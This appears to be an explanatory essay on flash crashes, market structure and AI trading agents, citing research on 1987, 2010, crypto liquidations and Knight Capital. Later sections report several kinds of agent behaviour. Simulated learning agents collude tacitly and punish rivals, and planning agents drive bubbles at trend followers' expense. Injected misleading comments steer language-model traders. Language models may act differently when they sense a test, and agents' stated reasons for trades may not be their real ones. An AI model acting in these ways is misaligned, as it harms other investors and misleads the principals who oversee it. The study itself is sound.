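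The dispute is about whether these sales were large enough to matter. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used the inquiry's data to put them at $13.75 billion over four trading days, or only 0.63% of the value of the shares on the NYSE. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, asked how selling one share in every 500 on the 19th could make the market fall by 20%. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz calculated that the sales should have caused only about a hundredth of the actual fall. Richard Roll pointed out that markets fell around the world, though the insurers sold only in the United States. *Financial Markets* (1988), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed the crash to a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading factors.

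Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that the sceptics made the wrong comparison. They estimated how large orders move prices from about 400,000 orders in US shares in 2001–2005, then scaled the result up to the whole market. In their theory, trading in the whole market runs about 225 times as fast as in a less liquid share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of such a share's daily volume every day for 225 days, which would obviously move its price. They applied this method to five episodes:

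| Sales | Percentage of an average day's trading | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who had borrowed to buy shares, October 1929 | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| Portfolio insurers, October 1987 | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| One customer's futures, 22 October 1987 | 2.3% | 6% | 22% |
| Société Générale's futures, January 2008 | 28% | 11% | 9% |
| One fund group's futures, 6 May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

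The predictions are much closer to the actual falls than those of the sceptics' method, which gives falls of 0.01–1.4%. But they are still too low by a factor of eight for 2010 and too high by almost a factor of two for 1929. All five episodes are also crashes with a known large seller, and a fairer test would include large sales that caused no crash. Still, the results seriously weaken the argument that portfolio insurance was too small to matter. It was probably a major reason the 1987 fall was so deep, but the estimate leaves about half of that fall unexplained.

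Failures in trading itself may explain part of the rest. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes the markets' ability to function as severely impaired. The inquiry also documented breakdowns in the arbitrage between futures and shares, which recurred in 2010.

### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The official account of the 2010 crash comes from a report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. It centres on the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 that trades electronically in Chicago. One contract was then worth about $55,000.

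| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | Worries about Greek debt had made the market nervous. The standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group's program began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, with no limit on price or time. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms, which had bought about 3,300 contracts, sold about 2,000 of them. The price fell 3%. |
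| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth, but increased their combined holding by only about 200. |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling. |
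| 3:08 | The E-mini was almost back to its price before the plunge. |

The selling program was a participation algorithm, so it sold more when trading volume rose. Volume can rise simply because the same contracts change hands more often. If high-frequency firms trading with one another push volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program raises its sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, although nobody wants to hold any more contracts.

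By the end, very small sales were moving the price. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME Group, which owned the exchange, told the US Senate that the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second. In that time, several traders together sold 1,100 contracts worth about $58 million. The five-second pause let buyers place new orders before anyone could trade again.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, in less than six minutes, while the price was rising. Heavy selling therefore wasn't enough to keep prices down once buyers had returned. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that traders first took the extremely fast selling as a sign of terrible news, then bought when no news came.

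In the stock market, many market makers had paused their programs because they no longer trusted the prices. Small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a chosen level, now reached nearly empty order books. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) found that the division of trading among many venues helped explain the most extreme price moves.

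### What the trading accounts show

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, which identify the buyer's and seller's accounts. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how much each one traded and held. Some accounts bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The paper calls the 16 most active of these "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers".

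As the price fell, investors making large changes to their positions sold, as a group, about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. The high-frequency accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so together they could take only a small fraction of the surplus. Most of it went to other traders, who could hold more, probably because many of them were hedging by selling shares at the same time.

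The high-frequency accounts kept trading on 6 May. Their share of trading volume fell from 34% over the previous three days to 29%, but total volume more than doubled. Second by second, they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, while market makers did the reverse. During the plunge, the high-frequency accounts' pattern stayed about the same, but the market makers' pattern changed.

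This is good evidence that high-frequency firms didn't start the crash, but weaker evidence that they didn't make it worse. A firm that always sells when its holding gets too large has little effect on a normal day, but a large effect when almost nobody else is buying. Just before the pause, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell sharply. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier draft, concluded that these firms had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse. The published abstract says only that their trading pattern didn't change. The draft's conclusion seems more relevant to a worried regulator, and the published results don't contradict it.

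The records also leave out orders that never traded, so they can't show how many offers to buy the high-frequency firms withdrew, or how other traders reacted to the fake sell orders that US prosecutors later attributed to the London trader Navinder Sarao.

### Did arbitrage fail first?

In the official account, arbitrage worked during the fall and passed the selling from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that it broke down. Suppose there are buyers for 1,000 contracts in the futures market and for the equivalent of 3,000 in exchange-traded funds. If arbitrage breaks down, a large seller of futures can reach buyers for only 1,000 contracts instead of all 4,000, and the futures price collapses even though plenty of people want to buy the funds.

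Their main evidence is that prices for the same asset moved apart. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports unusually large price differences between venues seconds before the crash, both in S&P 500 trading and in the 31 hardest-hit shares in the index. The shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first, according to Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* (INSEAD Knowledge). At the widest point, the E-mini cost over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index. A gap of that size would normally attract arbitrage programs almost at once.

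Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the large seller lost an extra $98.6–229.8 million, or about 2.4–5.6% of the value of its order. It sold most of its contracts after the breakdown, so it lost money in a crash that its own program likely helped cause.

The timing makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. When prices move very fast, some venues' quotes will be out of date, so the gaps may have been an early symptom of the crash. The E-mini also recovered more slowly than SPY, so part of the seller's extra loss came after the worst of the fall. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Both accounts may be partly right, with arbitrage passing on the selling for most of the fall and failing just before the worst of it.

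On the day the official report came out, the futures commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". That is true, but the causes played different roles. The debt crisis and the thin order book made the market fragile, and the large sale probably triggered the crash. The program's volume rule, the high-frequency firms' own selling, the withdrawal of market makers and perhaps the failure of arbitrage amplified it.

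The size of the sale doesn't explain the crash by itself. In earlier months, two orders of similar size had taken five and six hours, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva, while this one took about 20 minutes. A different setting on the same type of program might well have prevented the crash. People chose to sell $4.1 billion of futures regardless of price, and the program carried out those instructions probably much faster than they expected.

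### Treasuries, sterling and cryptocurrency

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds jumped and fell back within 12 minutes, with no news to explain it. The yield on ten-year Treasuries dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded, equivalent to a price move of roughly 1.4%. Five US agencies investigated and found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures an hour earlier had already led to heavy trading, and fewer orders than usual were waiting to be filled.

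Many of the banks' dealers widened their spreads or briefly stopped quoting, while the high-frequency firms kept their spreads narrow but offered to trade much less at those prices.

Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian morning of 7 October 2016, then quickly recovered much of the loss. A 2017 report from the Bank for International Settlements found several causes. Few people trade sterling at that hour, and those on duty often had less experience with the currency and lower risk limits. As the price fell, banks that had sold options had to sell more sterling to hedge, which is the same kind of feedback that portfolio insurance creates. A pause in sterling futures trading in Chicago probably made the fall worse, because some dealers relied on futures to set their own prices and withdrew from the market when futures trading stopped.

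The most important recent case is the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025, which began with real news, President Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange's program sells the position before this happens. Each forced sale can push the price low enough to force the next one. Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions within about a day, a record at the time, according to the data company CoinGlass.

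That figure is the value of the positions, not the amount that traders lost, and some exchanges publish only part of their data. Bitcoin didn't fully recover in the following days, so much of its fall was probably a response to the news. A better example of a flash crash is USDe, a token designed to stay near $1. It fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance but was still worth almost $1 elsewhere. This fits Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation if arbitrage failed, because sellers on Binance could then reach only the buyers there. Programs that used Binance's own price to value traders' collateral then forced more sales.

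The exchanges' programs also closed some profitable positions to cover losses that other customers couldn't pay. A market maker might own one coin and bet against a similar one as a hedge. If the exchange closes the bet, the market maker is exposed to a falling price and has a good reason to sell the coin too. The public record of these events comes mostly from exchanges and data companies and is much less complete than the account-level records from 2010.

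These cases have different triggers. A trigger can also be a mistake, such as Citigroup's erroneous sell order in the Nordic crash of 2022, or a false report. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of hackers who used the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 to report explosions at the White House. The mechanisms that amplify the fall are more alike. Some rule forces traders to sell as prices fall, and buyers withdraw because they have reached their limits or no longer trust the prices.

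### When do fast firms keep buying?

Crashes like the one in 2010 are too rare to show how high-frequency firms usually behave under stress. In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues therefore studied much smaller events. Their sample was the largest 0.1% of ten-second price moves in 40 large US stocks in 2008 and 2009, about 45,000 events. They used Nasdaq data that identify trades by high-frequency firms.

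On average, these high-frequency firms traded against the move, buying when other traders were selling heavily, and there was little evidence that they had caused it. But this was true only when a single stock was moving. When several stocks had extreme moves at the same time, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied, so their trading tended to push prices further in the same direction.

Risk limits are a plausible reason why firms would buy when one stock falls but not when many fall together. A firm that will hold at most $10 million of shares can buy $1 million of one falling stock and still have 90% of its capacity left. If 20 stocks fall together, buying $1 million of each would take $20 million, twice its limit. A firm can also hedge a fall in one stock by selling an index future, but this is expensive when everyone is selling the index.

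The result helps explain why studies of high-frequency firms in single stocks are often more favourable than accounts of market-wide crashes. The firms seem to help during small, frequent disturbances and to help least during rare, large ones. But the data predate the 2010 crash. News also probably justified many of the ten-second moves, so trading in the same direction wasn't always harmful.

### Are crashes more frequent now?

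Flash crashes can happen without algorithms. On 22 October 1987, three days after the great crash, S&P 500 futures opened in a Chicago trading pit where brokers still shouted their orders. The price fell 22%, from 258 to 200, while a broker sold 2,400 contracts for one customer. The broker then sold 651 more by mistake. The price rebounded within minutes and returned to the previous day's level within about two hours. This was a much larger percentage fall than the E-mini's in 2010.

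Large crashes are too rare for a confident comparison of their frequency before and after automation. Suppose a market had two in the 20 years before it automated and four in the 20 years after. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, there would be a 34% chance of at least four of the six falling in the later period.

Researchers can count smaller crashes instead. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US shares between 2006 and early 2011. Each lasted less than 1.5 seconds, moved the price by more than 0.8% and included at least ten price changes in the same direction. Programs almost certainly made such events more common, because clerks typing in quotes by hand could hardly have changed a price ten times in 1.5 seconds. But requiring ten price changes also makes the count useless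 for comparison with the 1980s, when a market with human dealers might have had one large price change after a long wait, which could be just as expensive for the seller.

For a better comparison, researchers would define a crash by its size relative to the market's normal volatility and by how much of it reversed, whether it took two seconds or 20 minutes. They would need data from many markets that automated at different times, like the 42 that Boehmer, Fong and Wu used to study trading costs. They would also have to allow for trading pauses, which have become more common since 2010 and may stop a fall before it counts as a crash. Finally, they would need records of large sales that caused no crash, to find out whether the same amount of selling has become more likely to cause one.

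Data from before automation are the hardest to get. Modern exchanges can record every cancelled order, but trading pits recorded little more than completed trades. If brokers in a pit stopped bidding for a minute in 1987, the records may show only that nobody traded.

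## What changes when trading agents learn for themselves?

The programs in these crashes followed rules that people had written, such as selling 9% of the last minute's volume. When several learning agents trade against each other, what works for one depends on what the others have learned so far. In simulated markets, such agents often end up competing less than they could, without being told to. Nobody has shown this in a real financial market. A simpler and probably more urgent worry is that agents with the same data, models or risk rules will make the same mistake, or sell at the same time.

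### One agent, three rounds

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with one number for each combination of a state (what it can see) and an action. The number estimates how much the agent will earn in the long run if it takes that action in that state. After every trade, the agent changes one number in the table:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + ρ × best value in the next state)

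Here α is the weight of the latest experience, and ρ is the discount factor on later profits. In a simple example, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and a buying agent's only information is whether the last price was normal or unusually high. In either case it can place a small or a large order, so its table has four numbers, which all start at 10.

In round 1 the price is normal. The agent rates the two orders equally and happens to pick the large one. It earns 4, and its buying pushes the price up. The best value in the "high" state is 10, so the value of a large order at a normal price becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 10) = 10.3.

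In round 2 the price is high, and the agent randomly tries a small order. It loses 2 and the price returns to normal, where the best value is now 10.3. The value of a small order at a high price falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2 + 0.9 × 10.3) = 9.73.

In round 3 the price is normal again, and the agent places a large order because 10.3 is more than 10. Other traders happen to buy at the same moment, the price jumps, and the agent loses 30. The value of a large order drops to 0.9 × 10.3 + 0.1 × (−30 + 0.9 × 10) = 7.17.

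The next time the price is normal, the agent will place a small order. The loss may have been bad luck, but the agent can learn this only by placing another large order, and its estimates now favor small ones. Q-learning programs therefore explore, meaning they sometimes pick an action at random. They usually do this less often over time.

### What a cartel would earn

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where agents like this trade against each other. In each round, two speculators learn what an asset will pay at the end of the round, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. They can't see each other's orders, or those of noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Another group of investors trades only on price, buying when it is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price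 and tries to keep both its holding and its pricing error small. The agents remember only the previous round's price and value, but even this requires a table of 46,500 numbers.

Judging the agents' profits requires knowing what they would earn as competitors and as a cartel. Suppose the asset is worth $1.20 more than usual, and each 1,000 shares the speculators buy raises its price by 10 cents.

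| | Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | 80 cents | $1,600 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 each | 60 cents | $1,800 each |
| One leaves the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | 75 cents | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Under competition, each speculator buys the amount that is best for itself given what the other buys. A cartel buys less, because each extra share raises the price of all the others. But either member can gain $225 by leaving the cartel for one round. If they then go back to competing, each earns $200 a round less than in the cartel, so two rounds of competition are enough to make leaving unprofitable, unless the speculators care little about the future.

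Dou and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. Their agents scored above 0 at every level of random trading the researchers tested. Scores were highest with very little random trading and with a great deal of it, for different reasons.

### Punishment in quiet markets

When there was little random trading, the agents scored about 0.75, meaning they earned about 10% more than competing agents would have. They did this by trading cautiously and punishing each other for trading too much.

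The researchers tested this by forcing one trained agent to place a larger order for a single round. That agent earned more, and the other lost money. In the next round both agents traded aggressively, which hurt them both, and soon afterwards they went back to trading cautiously. A large enough random order that moved the price had the same effect, while a very small one caused no reaction. The clearest evidence came from removing the last price from the agents' memory. The agents could no longer detect excessive trading, and their score fell to zero.

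The agents learn to punish without anyone programming them to, and without any concept of punishment. During early exploration, while their rivals trade at random, they learn that large orders usually pay best. As exploration fades, they all place large orders, the price moves a long way every round, and profits are poor. The tables then record a low value for the state that follows a big price move. A large order at a normal price leads to that state, so the value of that order gradually falls below the value of a small one. Once both agents place small orders, profits rise, which reinforces the choice. After a big price move, though, large orders still have the higher value in the tables, so the threat of more large orders deters either agent from moving the price.

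### Too much caution in noisy markets

When there is a lot of random trading, the price reveals very little about what the other agent did, so the agents can't use it to detect cheating. They still earn more than they would if they competed, because of the learning problem in round 3 above. Large orders have more variable results, so a run of bad luck eventually makes them look terrible, and the agent stops placing them. A run of good luck misleads the agent only briefly, because it repeats the action and soon learns the true average result. Each agent therefore becomes more cautious than is best for it, but it gains because its rival is too cautious as well.

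Dou and colleagues call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Their tests separate the two quite well:

| | Little random trading | A lot of random trading |
|---|---|---|
| Response when one agent trades more | Both trade aggressively in the next round | None |
| Effect of still more random trading | Extra profit falls | Extra profit rises |
| Effect of caring more about future profits | Extra profit rises | Almost none |
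| Source of the speculators' combined profit of 108 | Investors who ignore the news | The same investors (88) and noise traders (20) |

Most of that 108 is the ordinary reward for being well informed, and only about a tenth of it comes from weak competition.

The effects on the market are similar in both cases. In the example, the price reflects 80 cents of the $1.20 when the speculators compete but only 60 cents when they act as a cartel. The paper measures informativeness by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the random orders. A full cartel that trades a quarter less reduces this measure by 44%. Liquidity also falls, because the market maker holds more of each random order. With more than two speculators, prices became more informative and markets more liquid than under a cartel of the same size.

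### Agents that plan ahead

Agents that can plan may do more damage, because they can push a price away from the asset's value, not just slow its adjustment. In a second paper by the same three economists, the agents predict how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Goldstein describes simulations in which these agents respond to good news by driving the price too high, then sell to investors who buy because the price has been rising.

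Suppose news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. The agents buy until the price reaches $104, and the trend followers then push it to $106. The agents sell to them as the price falls back to $102. A trend follower who bought at $106 loses $4 a share.

This should be harder to coordinate than ordinary caution. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles. Once the price reaches $106, each agent has an incentive to sell before the other. And if one agent doesn't join in at the start, no bubble forms, so the other has little means of punishing it. The simulated agents overcame both obstacles with a more complicated version of the price-based punishment, at least when there were many trend followers. In a presentation of the results, Goldstein (2026) compares the joint selling at the end to a crash.

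The followers could also be language models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a finding that language models' forecasts extrapolate recent returns about three times as strongly as people's do. A language model that invests for a small saver might therefore be the kind of trader that a planning agent learns to exploit. No one seems to have tested the two together.

### Would this happen in a real market?

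The laboratory agents' strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. An agent that traded once a second during New York trading hours would need between three and about 8,500 years to complete that many rounds. At one trade per millisecond, it would need between a day and about eight and a half years. The market would have to stay the same throughout. A firm can speed this up by training its agent in a simulator, but the agent then learns to cooperate with simulated rivals, and real ones may respond differently.

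Each agent also had only one rival and faced no threat of new traders entering the market. In the example, a third informed trader who bought another 3,000 shares would cut the cartel members' profits from $1,800 to $900. When Dou and colleagues added speculators, the extra profit in quiet markets shrank once there were four or more. In noisy markets it grew, which makes sense if every additional agent is overcautious too, though an experienced human trader or a program with fixed rules might not be.

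In the main experiments, both agents used the same algorithm with the same settings, but the extra profits survived even when one agent's α was up to 100 times the other's. Better learning did remove most of the extra profits in noisy markets. The score fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 with the smallest values of α, which average over many more past trades. One agent could then gain by learning more carefully than its rival, and real trading firms pay people a lot of money to find such advantages. Dou and colleagues reply that agents allowed to choose their own α settled on high values, because an improvement by one would eventually lower profits for both. Competing firms seem unlikely to leave that choice to their agents.

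Goldstein thinks such experiments tell us more about real markets than experiments with people do, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, while an algorithm doesn't change its behavior because it is being studied. This is a good reason to trust the algorithm's behavior, but it doesn't show that the simulated market resembles a real one, and the results depend heavily on the amount of random trading, how many investors ignore the news and how fast the agents forget. The argument is also weaker for language models, which read a description of their situation and may well respond to signs that it is a test.

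The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from other industries. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), a widely cited 2019 paper showed that simple pricing algorithms could learn to collude without being instructed to. Researchers have since found signs of such collusion among German petrol stations. But petrol stations display their prices on large signs, so rivals can easily notice a cut. A trader has to guess from the market price what a rival has bought, so the petrol result supports the punishment route only for very quiet markets.

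The word "collusion" is also disputed. The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that it normally means a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues rule out any "agreement, communication, or intent". They define collusion as behaviour in which the agents earn more than competitors would, and each could gain in the short run by trading more, at the others' expense. The word seems reasonable for the quiet markets, where the agents punish each other much as members of a human cartel do, but it is misleading for the noisy ones, where each agent has simply learned badly. The other investors lose money in both cases, so the choice of word matters less to them than to lawyers.

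### Market makers that stop cutting prices

Learning can also weaken competition between market makers, which affects everyone who pays the spread. HEC Paris' *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes simulations by Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo. The simulated market makers sensibly raised their prices when they were more likely to be selling too cheaply. But they stopped undercutting each other too soon and charged well above the break-even price in Glosten and Milgrom's model.

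The earlier example with a share worth either $99 or $101 suggests why. The break-even selling price was $100.20, so a market maker who charges $100.30 earns an average of 10 cents a sale. But each sale either makes $1.30 or loses 70 cents. The agent needs almost 400 sales to estimate that average to within about 5 cents, and by then its rivals have probably changed their prices. An agent that happens to lose money on its first few sales at $100.30 may go back to $100.50 and stay there.

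With enough data, the market makers would learn to compete, but HEC Paris says this could take billions of trades. It also warns that regulators can't rely on the usual remedy, a smaller minimum price step, because it can backfire when the market makers are learning agents.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Agents can also harm a market without affecting each other's strategies at all. If 1,000 investors misjudge a share independently, most of their errors cancel out. If they all use the same language model, the errors may not. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error and r the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average error of N agents then has a variance of

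(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same however many agents there are.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated these numbers by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. For one model, the remaining variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so r was about 0.48. The average error of ten such agents has a variance of about 0.011, and increasing the number to a million would only reduce it to about 0.010.

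More capable models behaved more alike, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. This suggests that using several companies' models provides less protection than one would hope. But seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistics imply. The models' shared behavior may also have included sensible reactions to price trends or volatility. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) adds that even funds with completely different models will make the same trades if they read similar data and pursue similar goals.

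Similar behaviour can help a market when the agents are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a share whose value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. With all three language models tested, the price followed the value more closely as the models replaced random traders. When only language models were trading, the average gap between price and value was about $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious model, and $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded more aggressively. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the agents could see an estimate of the share's value.

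The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. With these comments, the gap grew as more language models traded, reaching five to seven times its baseline level. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price towards the true value, whereas every order had done so with neutral comments. The misleading comments were unusually persuasive because they also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, and no agent saw an opposing view. In a real market, some traders wouldn't have read them. Still, the experiment shows that the same agents can stabilise or destabilise a market depending on what they read.

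### Shared rules may matter more than shared models

Sharing a model doesn't necessarily make everybody sell at once. Kohli simulated a market in which automated advisers manage money for many clients, using the returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. The advisers get their opinions from a few AI providers. Half the clients also have an automatic volatility target, which reduces their shareholdings when prices swing more, and 30% have an automatic rule that halves their holdings after a 15% loss.

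The leading chatbot's share of usage in September 2026 suggests that one provider might serve 80.5% of the clients. Millions of clients would then have about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors. If providers split the clients evenly, that would rise only to the equivalent of 3.5 investors, because different companies' models still agree so much.

But replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the size of market-wide sell-offs by only 0.2%, which could easily be chance. An adviser that sells one share usually buys another, so advisers making the same choices mostly move money between companies. The risk rules, however, make clients reduce all their shareholdings at once. If a rule allows 12% volatility and measured volatility rises to 24%, the rule halves shareholdings on the same day for every client who has it. Portfolio insurance worked in much the same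 way in 1987, but for large institutions rather than savers.

When the advisers managed 5% of the market, their trading lowered the share index by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When they managed 15%, it lowered the index by at least 2.2%. Giving clients different volatility targets and loss limits reduced these sell-offs by about half, and spreading trades over five days reduced them by about a quarter. Advisers that checked each client every day and traded at once caused roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as much damage as advisers that had the same opinions but reviewed clients once a month, though the estimates are imprecise.

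Kohli also replayed past crises with the advisers managing 10% of the market. They deepened the 2020 fall, which was almost 40% without them, by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crisis of 2008, they raised the lowest point by about 1.5 points because they had sold early and were already buying again as volatility fell.

Concentration mattered a lot when false information reached only one provider's model. The index fell by about 1.05% if that provider was dominant, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the index fell by about the same amount however many providers there were.

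These sizes depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulated advisers follow formulas and aren't language models. The other investors appear only as an equation for how far trades move prices, so no hedge fund can buy the cheap shares during the forced selling or profit by selling ahead of it. The comparison between models and rules is more useful than any particular percentage, and the history of portfolio insurance makes its result plausible.

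### How two kinds of agent behave in a run

The kind of agent matters too. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learning agents with language models in a simulated run on an investment fund. Each investor can take out $1 now or stay for a later payment. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, which hurts those who stay.

Suppose the fund has 100 investors with $1 each, has to sell $1.20 of assets for each dollar it pays out, and will earn 10% on the rest. An investor who leaves gets $1. If nobody leaves, staying pays $1.10. If 50 leave, the fund sells $60 of assets, and the other 50 share the remaining $40 plus 10%, or 88 cents each. Staying is worthwhile only if no more than 31 leave. Everyone staying is therefore a stable outcome, but so is a run by all the investors who are free to leave.

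When the agents could observe how strong the investments were, both the Q-learning agents and the language models left when the prospects were terrible and stayed when they were excellent. In between, the Q-learning agents all made the same choice, with a sharp cutoff between leaving and staying. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, so some left and some stayed, even though they had identical instructions.

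The researchers then added a risk that the investments would pay nothing, while keeping the average return the same. This shouldn't matter to an investor who cares only about the average, and the language models behaved almost as before, but the Q-learning agents left far too often. An agent that had stayed and lost everything learned to avoid staying, so it rarely found out that staying usually paid off. The same bias that raised the speculators' profits by making them trade too cautiously causes a run here.

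When each investor received only a rough private estimate of the fund's prospects, the language models did better still. They made similar guesses about the other investors and left close to the point theory predicts. Q-learning agents again left too readily. Anand and colleagues conclude that language models improve stability but make behaviour less predictable. That is a fair summary of this game, but its investors had no shared news feed like the one that made the language models dangerous in the previous experiment.

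### How well do language models trade?

Tests on past prices are a poor guide to whether a language model will trade profitably, because its training data may include what happened next. Live tests avoid this problem, but those from 2025 were short and had mixed results.

In the best-known contest, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025. Two made money and four lost money, with the worst losing more than half its stake. LiveTradeBench, which gave 21 models live market data for 50 days that year, found that models ranked higher as chatbots didn't necessarily get better trading results.

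Neither test can show much about skill. Traders in Nof1's contest could borrow heavily. If a cryptocurrency typically moves 2.5% a day, it moves about 10% in 17 days, and a trader whose position is five times their own money gains or loses about 50%. Luck alone could produce most of the difference between the best and the worst model. All of these models now have much stronger successors, which may trade better.

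Longer tests would help, but the evidence would build up slowly. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5% a year, and its result in a typical year is 10 percentage points above or below that average. It would take about 16 years of trading to distinguish this agent from a lucky one with reasonable confidence, and no company will keep the same model on sale for that long. Even a good record might not last, since an advantage shrinks as other investors adopt the same model, much as it did in Shimao's simulations.

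A principal can more easily find out whether an agent trades too much, takes more risk than the principal wanted or acts on false news. These weaknesses can show up within days, and the principal can look for them before handing over any money. Kohli cites experiments in which attackers manipulated teams of trading agents by feeding one of them bad information. Kohli also cites evidence that the reasons agents give for their trades aren't reliably the real ones, so a principal should judge an agent by its orders rather than its explanations.

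## Who is responsible for what a trading program does?

The person or firm that uses a trading program is generally responsible for what it does, even if nobody wanted the trades. A regulator can fine a firm for poor controls without proving what anyone was thinking. But cancelling a contract or sending a trader to prison usually depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is much harder to establish if the program learned its own strategy.

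### Knight Capital: code that nobody had deleted

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unwanted trades. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg, one of this program's functions, in 2003, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange service for small investors, and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the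 eighth.

When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers had their shares. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Several ordinary checks could have prevented this or limited the damage:

| What happened | What was missing |
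|---|---|
| A technician missed one server | A second person to check the installation |
| The program traded far more shares than customers had ordered | An automatic comparison of orders going out with orders coming in |
| Unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit | A link that stopped new orders once the account passed its limit |
| Staff received 97 automatic emails about Power Peg before the market opened | An alert that somebody had to read and act on |
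| Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading | Instructions on when to disconnect it |

The engineers also made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' controls. That is less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the penalty probably gave it little extra reason to be careful. But Knight's controls also mattered to other people. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%, and some investors got worse prices as a result.

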